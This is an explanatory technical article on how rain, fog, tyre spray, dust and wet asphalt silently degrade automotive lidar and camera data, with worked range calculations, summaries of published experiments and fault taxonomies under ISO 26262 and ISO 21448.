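# Undetected degradation of lidar and camera data: how rain, wet roads and dirt mislead automated vehicles, and how to detect and report it

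## How lidar and cameras measure, and what counts as degraded input

Automated vehicles perceive the road with cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by sending out laser light and timing its reflection. Rain, fog, dust, a wet road and dirt on the sensor's window all reduce what lidar and cameras can measure. Often the data still arrive at the usual rate and in the usual format, and a vehicle that does not check their quality treats poor measurements as good ones. Data impaired in this way are degraded input, and the degradation is silent if the system has neither detected nor reported it.

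Judging whether a measurement is poor requires some knowledge of how the sensor makes it. The example here is a car driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a lidar that sits 1.8 m above the road and detects a given target at 150 m in clear air.

### Timing a pulse of light

The most common automotive lidar fires a laser pulse a few nanoseconds long in a known direction and detects the light that comes back. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) gives the distance as R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the time between sending and receiving. The product is halved because the light travels out and back. For a target at 150 m, the round trip takes one microsecond, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm. Other designs send a continuous beam and work out the delay from its phase or frequency.

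A scanning lidar repeats this measurement in one direction after another. The three-dimensional points it records in one scan form a point cloud. *Lidar Data*, from the manufacturer Ouster, documents a format in which each measurement holds the range in millimetres, an estimate of the surface's reflectivity, the strength of the returning signal in photons and the amount of ambient near-infrared light. Each column of measurements has a timestamp. Driver software then calculates each point's coordinates from its range and beam direction. The point structure in ROS's *Program Listing for File os_point.h*, part of a driver for this widely used robotics framework, stores those coordinates with the intensity, time, reflectivity and range.

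### Telling a return from noise

The receiver also collects sunlight, which makes its electrical signal fluctuate even when no pulse comes back. To separate reflections from these fluctuations, a lidar usually records a return only when the signal rises above a set threshold.

Guo sets that level at five times the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, it exceeds the threshold in fewer than 3 of every 10 million comparisons. In Guo's example, the lidar waits four microseconds for reflections, long enough to receive one from 600 m, and compares the signal with the threshold 400 times per pulse. This gives roughly one false trigger per 9,000 pulses. Lowering the threshold to four standard deviations would raise the rate to about one in 80. Designers have good reason to keep the threshold high, because on a sensor making a million measurements a second, that change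 would increase false returns (points where there is no solid object) from about a hundred a second to more than 12,000.

The detection threshold also reduces range. A reflection whose peak equals the threshold has a 50% chance of detection, because noise is as likely to push it above the threshold as below. Guo defines maximum range as the distance at which this happens, so by that definition a lidar with a range of 150 m misses the target at 150 m on about half of its pulses.

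Near the detection threshold, losing a little over half the light can make a lidar almost certain to miss a surface it would otherwise almost certainly detect. A reflection that peaks at seven standard deviations of the noise triggers the lidar 98% of the time, and one that peaks at three does so 2% of the time. The points the lidar still records are nearly all genuine. Even at the range limit in Guo's example, 99.977% of triggers come from the laser pulse and the rest from noise. A check that tests only whether recorded points are genuine would therefore find very little wrong.

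### How much light comes back

Whether a reflection clears the threshold depends on the received power, which Guo derives by following the light along its path. On the way out, air containing drops or particles removes some of it. The extinction coefficient, α, is the rate per metre at which this happens, and a fraction exp(−αR) of the light survives a distance R. The surface reflects a fraction ρ of what arrives and, if it is matt, scatters it over a whole hemisphere. The receiver's opening catches a share of that scattered light which shrinks with the square of the distance. The light also has to cross the same air a second time, which brings in another factor of exp(−αR). Multiplying these together gives the lidar equation:

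received power ∝ ρ × exp(−2αR) / R²

The equation leaves out the constant factors, which are the laser's power, the receiver's size and efficiency, and the cosine of the angle at which the beam meets the surface. It also assumes that the target is wider than the beam. A thin pole or a wire catches a smaller share of the beam the farther away it is, so its return fades faster than the equation predicts.

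In clear air α is close to zero, so received power falls roughly with the square of distance, and doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. Received power is also proportional to the surface's reflectivity. If the example car meets a surface that reflects a quarter as much light as the target it can detect at 150 m, and the noise is the same, that surface reaches the 50% point at 75 m, even in perfect weather and with a clean window.

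The lidar equation represents light lost to weather as an exponential term. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) models the return from a solid object in fog as the clear-air return multiplied by exp(−2αR), where α is the extinction coefficient and R is the distance to the object, and adds a second term for light that the fog scatters back. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) allows for non-uniform air by adding up the extinction along the path, so a short cloud of spray weakens the signal only over the cloud's own length.

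In clear air, the laser return weakens with distance towards a constant level of noise from sunlight. A surface reflects as much sunlight into the receiver at 150 m as at 20 m, because the receiver's field of view takes in a larger patch of a more distant surface, which cancels the loss from distance. A stronger laser would help, but eye-safety rules limit its strength (*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*).

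### Why a camera has to infer distance

A camera measures light that is already in the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a lens, a body, a colour filter, an image sensor and a processor. The lens sends light from each direction to its own spot on the image sensor, the filter lets one colour through to each pixel, and the processor reconstructs a full-colour image from the result. None of these parts records how far the light has travelled, so distance has to come from geometry, for instance by comparing the views of two cameras or by comparing an object's size in the image with its assumed real size. One of the cameras that Possenti and colleagues use has 2,448 pixels across a view of 81 degrees. A car 2 m wide at 150 m covers about 19 of them near the middle of the image, so an error of one pixel in its width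 changes the distance estimated from its size by about 8 m. Blur that would be trivial in a photograph can therefore matter when estimating distance. Every pixel in a frame also holds a value, whether the light came from a pedestrian or from a drop of water on the glass, so no direction in the image is ever empty.

### Working, missing and degraded

A sensor is working when it delivers the data it would deliver in clear conditions with a clean window. Its input is missing when data do not arrive or the sensor marks them as invalid. Its input is degraded when data arrive in the normal format but contain less information about the scene, or wrong information.

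Missing input is comparatively easy to recognise. Ouster's format has a status bit that separates valid columns of measurements from dropped or masked ones, an error bit, and, in its standard mode, a checksum that lets the computer confirm that a packet arrived intact. Mud on the window can leave all three unchanged. Possenti and colleagues use the similar term "silent failure" for a crash in a driver or communication link that stops the data altogether, which is missing input rather than silent degradation.

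Old data are a borderline case of degraded input. If a lidar freezes and keeps sending its last good scan, each packet may look normal even though the scene has changed. When the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, a scan that is 0.1 s old places every stationary object ahead 3 m too far away. Such a scan is degraded, although a timestamp check can catch it unless the sensor has stamped the old data with a new time.

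For lidar, the main difficulty is interpreting the reading in a single direction. Ouster's range field is zero when the sensor detects nothing, and that can still be a valid measurement. A zero can arise in at least four ways.

A lidar beam may produce no return because it went into open sky, in which case the missing return is correct. The beam may also have hit a dark surface. *SurfFill* (2025), a paper on filling gaps in lidar scans, describes how a lidar misses such a surface completely when the return is too weak to stand out from background noise. Or the beam may have hit a mirror-like surface, such as a pane of glass or polished metal, and bounced away from the receiver. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) notes that outdoors the reflected beam may go into the sky. If it instead hits another object and comes back by way of the mirror,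 the lidar can record a false return behind the mirror. With a mirror 10 m away and an object 8 m from the mirror, the false return would appear at 18 m. Finally, something may be blocking the sensor's window and preventing the light from leaving properly.

The example car's lidar records the same range value, zero, for open sky, which is harmless, and for a black car it fails to detect at 80 m, which is dangerous. Counting the empty directions is not enough to show whether the lidar is degraded, because a healthy lidar on an open plain has many and a badly degraded one in a tunnel may have few. The count has to be compared with what the lidar should detect in that scene. Other fields can help narrow down the cause. For example, Ouster's format includes a window value, the raw signal from very close range, which can indicate a blockage.

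If the baseline is the same sensor in clear conditions, missing the dark surface in clear air is an ordinary limit of a working lidar. Possenti and colleagues nevertheless list it among their sensor faults, as "incomplete echo". Someone specifying a degradation monitor (hardware or software that estimates how far a sensor's performance has fallen) has to decide which baseline applies, or two teams will count different things as degradation.

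### Fault or limitation

Safety engineers also distinguish a broken sensor from one in conditions it cannot handle. The international road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. A second such standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers systems that are free of these faults but can still behave dangerously, for example because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly.

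The second standard has its own chain of cause and effect, which begins with a triggering condition. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, defines this as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction and possibly lead to a hazardous event. For the example car, heavy rain could be the triggering condition, and the lidar's limited range in rain is the performance insufficiency. A stopped vehicle missing from the point cloud is what ISO calls an output insufficiency, and driving on towards that vehicle at 30 m/s is the hazardous behaviour. Every component may be meeting its specification throughout, so a self-test that looks only for broken parts can pass.

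Possenti and colleagues recently proposed a taxonomy that sorts camera, lidar and radar problems by root cause into hardware, environment, calibration (here meaning a sensor's alignment and internal geometry), software, and combinations of these. It comes with a toolkit for injecting the same problems into recorded data. They assign hardware, calibration and software problems mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental ones, such as rain, fog, wet ground and dirt on the sensor window, to ISO 21448. They call all of these problems "faults", which is a broader use of the word than in ISO 26262.

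An earlier classification, in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020), differs in some cases. It uses the preliminary version of ISO 21448 and assigns only defective internal parts to ISO 26262.

| Problem | Possenti and colleagues | Goelles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failing laser or receiver | ISO 26262 | ISO 26262 |
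| Rain or fog in the air | ISO 21448 | ISO 21448 |
| Dirt or water on the cover | ISO 21448 | ISO 21448 |
| Cracks | ISO 26262 (lens) | ISO 21448 (cover) |
| Sensor shifted on its mounting | mainly ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |

They agree on rain and dirt, the cases that matter most for silent degradation, but disagree on physical damage. Some cases have no clear category. Possenti and colleagues count a worn seal that lets moisture into a lidar as a hardware fault, but water entering a sensor housing as an environmental one. A cracked lens that then collects condensation does not clearly belong under either standard. ISO's overview lists the effects of weather under both. The boundary may also change, because ISO marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025.

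Neither classification shows how often these problems occur on the road. Possenti and colleagues built theirs from published research and derived the combined faults by pairing single ones. Of the 95 publications on lidar that Goelles and colleagues analysed, 46 mentioned unfavourable environmental conditions and two covered mounting problems. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study up to 2019. A designer can use the categories to check for gaps in a list of hazards, but needs field data to rank the hazards.

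## What rain, fog, spray and dust in the air do to lidar

Drops and dust particles in the air weaken a lidar's beam on its way out and back. This attenuation makes real points disappear from the point cloud. The drops and dust also reflect some light straight back to the receiver, which is called backscatter. If the backscatter exceeds the detection threshold, the lidar records a false return at the distance of the drop or dust. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) describes both effects.

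### Why drop size matters

A particle scatters light strongly when it is at least about as large as the wavelength. Most automotive lidars use a wavelength of 905 nm, a little under a thousandth of a millimetre. A typical fog droplet is about ten times that size and a typical raindrop about two thousand times, so both scatter laser light. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, much larger than a fog droplet, so it passes through fog almost unaffected.

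For lidar, the main difference between rain and fog is how finely the water divides. A drop much larger than the wavelength removes about twice the light that would have hit it, because it also diffracts light passing close by. Adding this up for drops of equal size gives an approximate extinction coefficient:

α ≈ 3w / d

Here w is the volume of water per unit volume of air, and d is the drop's diameter. Fog with 0.1 g of water per cubic metre, in droplets 0.01 mm across, has an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre. Rain at 25 mm/h, in 2 mm drops falling at 7 m/s, holds about ten times as much water but has a coefficient of only 0.0015 per metre.

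The number of drops affects what the false returns look like. A cubic metre of that fog holds about 190 million droplets, so every pulse steadily loses a lot of light and strong backscatter builds up close to the sensor. A cubic metre of the rain holds about 240 drops, and a beam 1 cm square meets a drop in its first 10 m on about one pulse in five. Most of these reflections are too weak to record, but a drop very close to the sensor can produce an isolated false return. Rain therefore mostly causes a mild loss of light and scattered false points. Dust and tyre spray also contain many fine particles, but they form local clouds with an edge.

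### How much range the lidar loses

At the limit of its range, a lidar receives the same minimum power whether the air is clear or foggy. If R₀ is the range in clear air and R is the new range, the lidar equation gives exp(−2αR) / R² = 1 / R₀². Taking the square root and rearranging leaves:

R × exp(αR) = R₀

It can be solved by trying a few values of R. The table gives the solutions for the example car's target, which the lidar can detect at 150 m in clear air, and for a surface that reflects a quarter as much light.

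| Condition | α (per metre) | Range for the 150 m target | Range for the 75 m surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.002 | 118 m | 66 m |
| Fog, visibility about 100 m | 0.03 | 42 m | 30 m |

At 30 m/s, a car covers 150 m in 5 seconds and 42 m in 1.4 seconds, so a shorter detection range lowers the speed at which it can drive safely. In clear air, lidar can detect a target twice as far away if the target reflects four times as much light, but in this fog the range increases by only 12 m. Making the laser four times as powerful has the same effect.

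Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the light remains, which is about 3/α. That definition concerns visible light, but Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, cite laboratory work in which attenuation did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nm when visibility was below 500 m. The conversion should therefore also hold for a 905 nm lidar in thick fog.

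The table's coefficient for rain, 0.002 per metre, is less certain. *BLAINDER*, a tool for simulating depth sensors, calculates α as a constant times the rain rate raised to a power. It lists two pairs of values from different experiments, a constant of 0.01 with a power of 0.6 and a constant of 0.063 with a power of 0.37. At 25 mm/h, these give an α of 0.07 and 0.2. If the unit is per metre, the example car's range falls to 26 m or 12 m. If it is per kilometre, the loss is ten to thirty times smaller than 0.002 per metre would cause. Neither unit supports the table's coefficient, but the estimate from drop size does, since 0.002 per metre corresponds to about 33 mm/h of rain in 2 mm drops.

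### Measurements in rain

Kim, Park and Kim (2023) drove a car past roadside signs in artificial rain and fog on a test road in South Korea (*Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*). The car carried a 32-channel, 905 nm lidar about 1.8 m above the road. The signs were 60 cm square and came in five materials. The researchers measured them at distances from 10 to 50 m, with five drives for each combination of distance and weather.

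The table shows the average number of points on each sign at 30 m. Where not all five drives produced points, the number that did is in brackets.

| Sign | Clear | Rain, 20 mm/h | Rain, 40 mm/h | Fog, 50 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retroreflective film | 23.8 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Aluminium | 19.0 | 18.4 | 10.8 (4) | 7.7 (3) |
| Steel | 22.8 | 20.8 | none | none |
| Transparent plastic | 6.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 (2) | none |
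| Black sheet | 9.4 | 1.6 | 6.7 (3) | none |

Retroreflective film, used on many road signs, sends light back towards its source, so weather hardly affects lidar measurements of it. A test that used only such signs would make lidar seem almost unaffected by weather.

The averages also leave out drives in which the lidar missed the sign. At 20 m in the thickest fog, the average for steel is 4% higher than in clear air, but it comes from a single drive because the lidar recorded nothing on the other four. The averages therefore need to be read alongside the number of drives in which the lidar detected the sign. The paper's text also overstates the loss of points on aluminium at 20 m in fog. It gives a fall of 81–86%, but the table shows the count falling to 81–86% of its clear-weather value.

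Rain can increase the number of lidar points from an object, so more points do not always mean better conditions. At 10 m, the plastic sign produced 18 points in clear air and 60 in rain of 20 mm/h. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to drops on the sign, which reflect light that would otherwise pass through the plastic.

The same data help settle which unit the rain formula uses. If its smaller result were per metre, only about 0.2% of the light would get through 20 mm/h rain to a sign 50 m away and back. But at that distance the aluminium sign kept 95% of its points and 89% of its intensity, the strength the lidar reports for each return.

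Some of the loss in these tests probably came from water on the sign or drops on the lidar's window, not from rain in the air. In rain of 20 mm/h, the steel sign's intensity was 50% of its clear-weather value at 10 m, 48% at 30 m and 53% at 50 m. Loss in the air should grow with distance. Attenuation of 0.002 per metre, for example, would leave 96% of the light at 10 m and 82% at 50 m. The comparison is rough because this lidar does not report raw signal strength. In clear air, its intensity reading for steel rose from 12 at 10 m to 137 at 50 m.

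A chamber test in South Korea found a much steeper loss with distance. Choe, Cho and Chung (2023), in *Performance Verification of Autonomous Driving LiDAR Sensors under Rainfall Conditions in Darkroom*, pointed a 905 nm lidar at panels of known reflectivity in a chamber 35 m long. These are the average intensities for a panel that reflects 50% of the light:

| Distance | No rain | Rain, 40 mm/h | Share remaining |
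|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 54.9 | 34.8 | 63% |
| 20 m | 47.9 | 8.1 | 17% |
| 30 m | 44.8 | 4.7 | 10% |

If intensity were proportional to received power, these losses would mean an α of 0.02 to 0.045 per metre, which is in the range of fog. The drop-size estimate for this rain rate is 0.0024 per metre. Finer drops could explain much of the gap, because drops 0.5 mm across falling at 2 m/s would give 0.033 per metre at the same rain rate. But intensity cannot be proportional to power across the whole scale, because a retroreflective traffic sign at 30 m kept 90% of its intensity in the same rain. The test is good evidence that artificial rain can weaken returns severely, but it is a poor basis for calculating the loss in natural rain.

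Outdoor measurements suggest that natural rain can also impair lidar more than the drop-size estimate predicts. Choe and colleagues summarise a six-month study by Linnhoff and colleagues (2022) that used three lidars and a target 50 m away. Detection began to worsen at 10 mm/h and had almost ceased at 50 mm/h, although by that estimate the air would still let through about 74% of the light at 50 mm/h. The 118 m in the range calculation includes only loss in the air, so it would be safer to treat it as a best case.

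The chamber test also shows why a degradation monitor should not rely on the number of points. On the 50% panel facing the lidar, the point count stayed stable at every rain rate, even at 30 m, where the intensity had fallen by nine tenths, because each return was still above the detection threshold. When Choe and colleagues turned the panel by 60 degrees at the same distance, the lidar recorded nothing in rain of 40 mm/h. It also stopped detecting asphalt at 20 m once the rain reached 30 mm/h. The point count can therefore stay stable until just before the lidar loses the target, while intensity gives earlier warning.

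### Measurements in fog

Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo, in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. The chamber could hold visibility steady and produce fog with either small or large droplets. A person moved panels along the chamber until each lidar could no longer detect them. When visibility was below 40 m, none of the lidars could detect a panel at 25 m, even one that reflected 90% of the light.

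The range equation agrees well with this result. Velodyne's specification gives a range of 120 m for a surface that reflects 80% of the light. A visibility of 40 m corresponds to an α of 0.075 per metre, for which the equation gives a range of 22 m. The measured range might have been slightly shorter with dry panels, because the panels got wet in the fog and can reflect more light straight back when wet.

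Droplet size affected the four lidars less than visibility did. At a visibility of about 13 m, all four did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with larger ones. In thinner fog, they did equally well in both or slightly better with small droplets. This is reassuring for designers because visibility is easier to measure than droplet size.

Fog also seemed to make one lidar's automatic control set the power too low. The newer Velodyne model has manual power settings up to level 7, but its automatic control used level 5 on average in fog. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong reflections from nearby droplets caused the sensor to reduce its power, and that it then stopped increasing power once it had recorded any point. A higher manual setting gave more range, but in clear air or light fog, high power could saturate the receiver.

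Lidars that operate at 1,550 nm may do better in heavy fog. Dreissig and colleagues attribute this to the higher emitted power that eye-safety limits permit at that wavelength. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021), Choe and colleagues give the same explanation for a chamber result in which a 1,550 nm lidar kept a stable number of points across rain rates from 20 to 120 mm/h. But according to the range equation, with an α of 0.03 per metre, a laser four times as powerful would increase the example car's range only from 42 m to about 56 m.

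### Tyre spray

A vehicle driving fast on a wet road throws up spray that hangs behind it and moves with it. *Reconstruction and Synthesis of Lidar Point Clouds of Spray* (2022) describes how spray causes false returns, and notes that researchers have paid it relatively little attention. Spray data is also hard to collect because it requires fast vehicles and certain weather, such as heavy rain. In that study, adding simulated spray to the training data significantly improved vehicle detection on real spray data.

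The position of false returns matters as much as their number. Dreissig and colleagues cite experiments in which spray formed clusters. Isolated points from raindrops are easy to recognise as noise, but a cluster moving at traffic speed resembles a vehicle.

Spray also weakens returns from whatever is behind it. For a cloud of thickness L between the car and the target, the range equation becomes R = R₀ × exp(−αL). For example, a cloud 5 m thick with an α of 0.1 per metre would reduce the example car's range from 150 m to 91 m, but only in directions that pass through the cloud. An average over the whole scan could hide this loss, even though it occurs in the direction of the vehicle ahead.

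### Why dust can look solid

During the DARPA Urban Challenge, an early US competition for driverless cars, a winning vehicle called Boss mistook dust for an object, according to *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* (Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues, 2022). In a tunnel test described in *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024), a dust cloud looked like a wall in the point cloud, and the vehicle's software treated it as an obstacle.

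Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, measured the pulses returning to a commercial lidar through dust. They found that when the lidar detected dust, it measured the distance to the front edge of the cloud rather than to random points inside it. Neighbouring beams therefore produce points that line up along that edge, which makes the cloud resemble a solid surface.

In a garage test for *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*, Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021) released flour, cement and calcium carbonate 6 m in front of two lidars, with a car at 16 m and a truck at 40 m. The front of the cloud reflected more light than the back. The lidars could still detect both vehicles through a thin cloud, but a dense cloud hid the vehicles completely.

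Phillips and colleagues found that dust began to affect lidar measurements when less than about 71–74% of the light got through, though this varied considerably with conditions. The lidar could still measure a low-reflectivity target when only 6% got through, and a retroreflective one at 2%. Over much of the range between these limits, a pulse can produce one detectable reflection from the dust and another from the target behind it. Whether the dust hides the target then depends partly on which reflection the lidar records.

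The chance of a dust return also rises predictably with the amount of dust. In field and laboratory tests with two types of lidar, Goodin, Durst and Prevost found that this chance correlated strongly (R² above 0.95) with the dust's optical depth, which is the extinction coefficient multiplied by the thickness of the cloud. Phillips and colleagues found that dust was less of a problem far from the sensor, and Hadj-Bachir and colleagues found that its backscatter weakened with distance.

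### Which return the lidar keeps

Many lidars let the user choose what to record when one pulse produces several reflections. The first return is the nearest valid reflection, the last return is the farthest, and the strongest return has the most received power. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026) describes the strongest return as the usual preference for automotive lidar. This makes sense in clear air because the strongest reflection most likely comes from a real target.

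Nearby dust can produce a stronger return than a car farther away. Because received power falls with the square of distance, dust at 10 m needs to reflect only a sixteenth as much light as a car at 40 m to produce an equally strong return. That fraction is even smaller when the dust cloud also weakens the car's reflection.

| Situation | First return | Strongest return | Last return |
|---|---|---|---|
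| Thin dust in front of a car, both detectable | dust | dust or car | car |
| Dense dust, no detectable reflection from the car | dust | dust | dust |
| Thin pole in front of a wall, clear air | pole | pole or wall | wall |

Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, compared two of these settings on an automated dump truck. When the lidar reported the strongest return, nearby dust dominated the point cloud. When it reported the last return, the point cloud kept more of the ground and the objects behind the dust, so they preferred that setting for construction sites.

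Keeping only the last return is not a safe default everywhere, because it can remove a near object from the data, as with the pole in the table. A lidar beam has a finite width, so part of it can hit the edge of the near object while the rest continues to a surface behind, which produces the last return. Keeping only the last return also removes evidence of dust, so a monitor that counts dust points may find few of them even when the air is very dusty.

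In fog, using the last return helped only a little. Bijelic and colleagues counted points around a car in their fog chamber, and the last return came closer to the clear-air count than the strongest return did. But the two settings gave almost the same maximum range, and combining multiple returns with adjusted noise thresholds added only a few metres.

Reported intensity can help to separate dust from solid objects, and some filtering software uses it to label false returns. In tests with a leaf blower, Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues found that dust points had intensities between 0 and 10 on a scale up to 255, while almost 88% of other points were above 8. Otsuki and colleagues explain that nearby dust can have a low reported intensity and still be selected as the strongest return, because some lidars correct the reported intensity for distance but may choose the strongest return by a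 different measure.

A lidar with a dual-return mode can keep both the strongest and the last return. If they are the same reflection, the Velodyne VLP-32C also reports the second-strongest, according to *Sensor and Sensor Fusion Technology in Autonomous Vehicles*. Keeping two returns preserves evidence of both the dust and the object behind it but produces more data. Because of a data-rate limit, dual-return mode reduced the horizontal resolution of the newer Velodyne lidar in the fog tests by about 30%.

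## What a wet road does to lidar

Rain still affects lidar after it reaches the ground. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) found that wet roads were the main cause of missing road points in the bad-weather driving data they analysed. A wet road can also act as a mirror and produce false returns below the road surface.

### How asphalt changes as it gets wet

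Dry asphalt is matt, so it reflects a little light back to the lidar even when the beam arrives at a low angle. When the road gets wet, water first fills the asphalt's pores. The wet material then absorbs more of the light and scatters more of the rest forward, so the surface looks darker, according to Vargas Rivero, Gerbich and colleagues (2020) in *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor Based on Detections on Asphalt*. They cite average reflectivity losses across various materials of around 10% at 900 nm and 30% at 1,500 nm.

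Those figures are close to the two common lidar wavelengths, 905 and 1,550 nm. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes a comparison in which dry objects generally reflected better at 1,550 nm, but the 905 nm laser lost much less performance in rain, in fog and on wet objects. Eye-safety limits permit higher power at 1,550 nm, but that extra power has to make up for a larger loss on wet surfaces.

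Asphalt may lose far more reflectance when wet than the average material does. Vargas Rivero and colleagues also cite its albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, as 0.12 when dry and 0.03 when wet, a 75% drop. Albedo covers the whole solar spectrum, so this drop does not translate directly into a loss at 905 nm, but allowing for only a 10% loss on a wet road is probably too optimistic.

Once the pores are full, a thin film of water forms on top, and some of the light reflects off it without reaching the asphalt. Where the water is deep enough to cover the stones, its surface is smooth and level and reflects light like a mirror, and the asphalt underneath matters much less.

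### Why the angle matters so much

How much light the water reflects depends on the angle of the beam. The example car's lidar is 1.8 m above the road, so its beam meets the road 30 m ahead at an angle of 3.4 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 1.8/30). According to Fresnel's equations, a smooth water surface with a refractive index of 1.33 reflects 69% of unpolarised light at that angle. All the reflected light continues forward, away from the sensor.

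The remaining 31% enters the film and reaches the asphalt, which scatters some of it back. Only 31% of that scattered light gets through the water surface on its way back to the lidar. The road's return is therefore at most 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%, of what it would be without the film.

| Distance ahead | Angle to the road | Light reflected forward | Most that can remain of the road's return |
|---|---|---|---|
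| 1.8 m | 45° | 3% | 95% |
| 5 m | 20° | 14% | 75% |
| 10 m | 10° | 34% | 44% |
| 20 m | 5.1° | 57% | 18% |
| 30 m | 3.4° | 69% | 10% |
| 50 m | 2.1° | 80% | 4% |

A laser emitting polarised light would do somewhat better or worse, depending on the direction of polarisation. At 30 m, the film reflects either 62% or 76% of the light. Hahner and colleagues could not find out which polarisation their lidar used because the manufacturer keeps it secret, so their model assumes the more favourable one.

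The beam's angle also limits what a fixed test site can show. In their nine-month outdoor experiment, Vargas Rivero and colleagues mounted the lidar on a roof so that its beam met the asphalt at about 44 degrees. They chose this steep angle because reflection from water rises rapidly at shallower angles. A car's lidar would lose much more light on the same wet surface 30 m ahead.

### How road points disappear

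Even a dry road is hard for lidar to detect far ahead. Its return falls with the cube of distance because the beam hits the road at a lower angle and spreads over a longer patch. If the example lidar can just detect dry asphalt at 60 m, a smooth film of water reduces that range to about 28 m, and the road beyond that is missing from the point cloud. A vehicle standing there can still produce many points because its rear faces the beam.

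This is close to a worst case, because real asphalt is rough and the stones that stick out of a thin film of water still scatter light back. Hahner and colleagues allow for this by comparing the water's depth with the depth of the road's texture, which they set at 1.2 mm. They show their simulation beside a real highway scan with 0.53 mm of water. At that depth, their model treats 44% of the surface as wet and the rest as dry. It then deletes every road point whose calculated intensity is below the noise level.

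*SPG* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared dry and rainy lidar scans that Waymo's cars recorded in Kirkland, Washington. Of up to 163,800 points per scan, an average of 25,100 were missing from the dry scans and 42,800 from the rainy ones. The missing points include open sky and wet vehicles as well as road, so the difference doesn't measure road loss alone. The average vehicle had 304 points in the dry scans and 222 in the rainy ones. A detection model trained almost entirely on dry scans scored 56 on the dry set and 35 on the rainy one for average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections.

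Common scores for ground detection can completely hide the loss of road points on a wet road. Li and Schwieger (2026), in *FugSeg*, used 6,028 rainy and 12,757 dry scans from Boston to test software that separates ground points from objects. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.8% in rain and 97.0% in dry weather. But the score covers only points that the lidar recorded. If the lidar missed half the road and the software labelled every recorded point correctly, the score would be perfect. The test also left out points that the dataset labels as noise. A degradation monitor needs a different measure, such as the share of beams aimed at the road that return a road point.

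### How points appear below the road

The light that water reflects forward may hit an object and return to the lidar by way of the water. The lidar then records a false return below the road, just as a mirror image appears behind the mirror. If the beam bounces off a puddle 30 m ahead and then rises 6 cm per metre, it hits a car 40 m ahead at a height of 0.6 m. The false return appears at the same distance ahead, but 0.6 m below the road.

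The same result holds for any flat, level mirror. If the water surface is at height zero, an object point at height h produces a false return at height −h, directly below the real one:

(x, y, h) → (x, y, −h)

These false returns can be stronger than genuine ones from the road. The light reflects off the puddle twice, at 69% each time, which leaves just under half of it. A dark car panel that faces the beam and reflects 10% of the light would still send back nearly four times as much via the puddle as dry asphalt would at 30 m. *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing* (Kashani, Olsen and colleagues, 2015) shows an example in which reflections off water have lower intensity than direct returns. However, low intensity alone is a poor test for false returns, because the genuine road points nearby are also faint.

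Car bodies, as well as water, can cause lidar points to appear below the road. *GroundGrid* (Steinke, Goehring and Rojas, 2024) shows some points about 1.5 m too low in a widely used driving dataset, where the beam had bounced off the lower body of a car onto the ground. A monitor that treats every low point as evidence of a wet road would raise false alarms beside parked cars.

Simulated wet roads may contain no mirrored points. The "wet ground" setting in *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark for lidar perception, dims or deletes road points and leaves the others unchanged. Software can therefore do well on it and still fail when a reflection makes an upside-down car appear under the road.

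### What this does to the driving software

Most lidar software that does not use machine learning starts by finding the ground, according to *GHySSeg* (2026). The open-source driving software Autoware includes a method that works outward from the vehicle in each direction and uses the height and angle of points to label them as ground. On a wet road, this method has nothing to label beyond a certain distance, and mirrored points give it the wrong height.

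A few mirrored points can make real road look like an obstacle. If a ground plane is fitted through the road under the example car and the false return 0.6 m below the road at 40 m, the plane tilts down by 0.9 degrees. The real road surface at 40 m then appears to be 0.6 m above the ground, and the car might brake for it. *Outlier-Robust Long-Term Robotic Mapping Leveraging Ground Segmentation* (2024) shows this kind of failure in an established method, which rejected genuine ground points because of noisy points below the ground. Its remedy is to reuse the planes already fitted to neighbouring areas.

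Missing road points affect the free-space estimate, which is the area the software treats as safe to drive into. The effect depends on how the software handles a beam with no return. If it assumes the beam hit nothing, it marks the space along the beam as free, even if the road has a drop there. If it requires a road point before marking an area as drivable, most of a wet road becomes unknown, and the vehicle may slow down or stop. GroundGrid fills gaps by interpolating the ground height from neighbouring cells, which gives the right height for a puddle but not for a trench.

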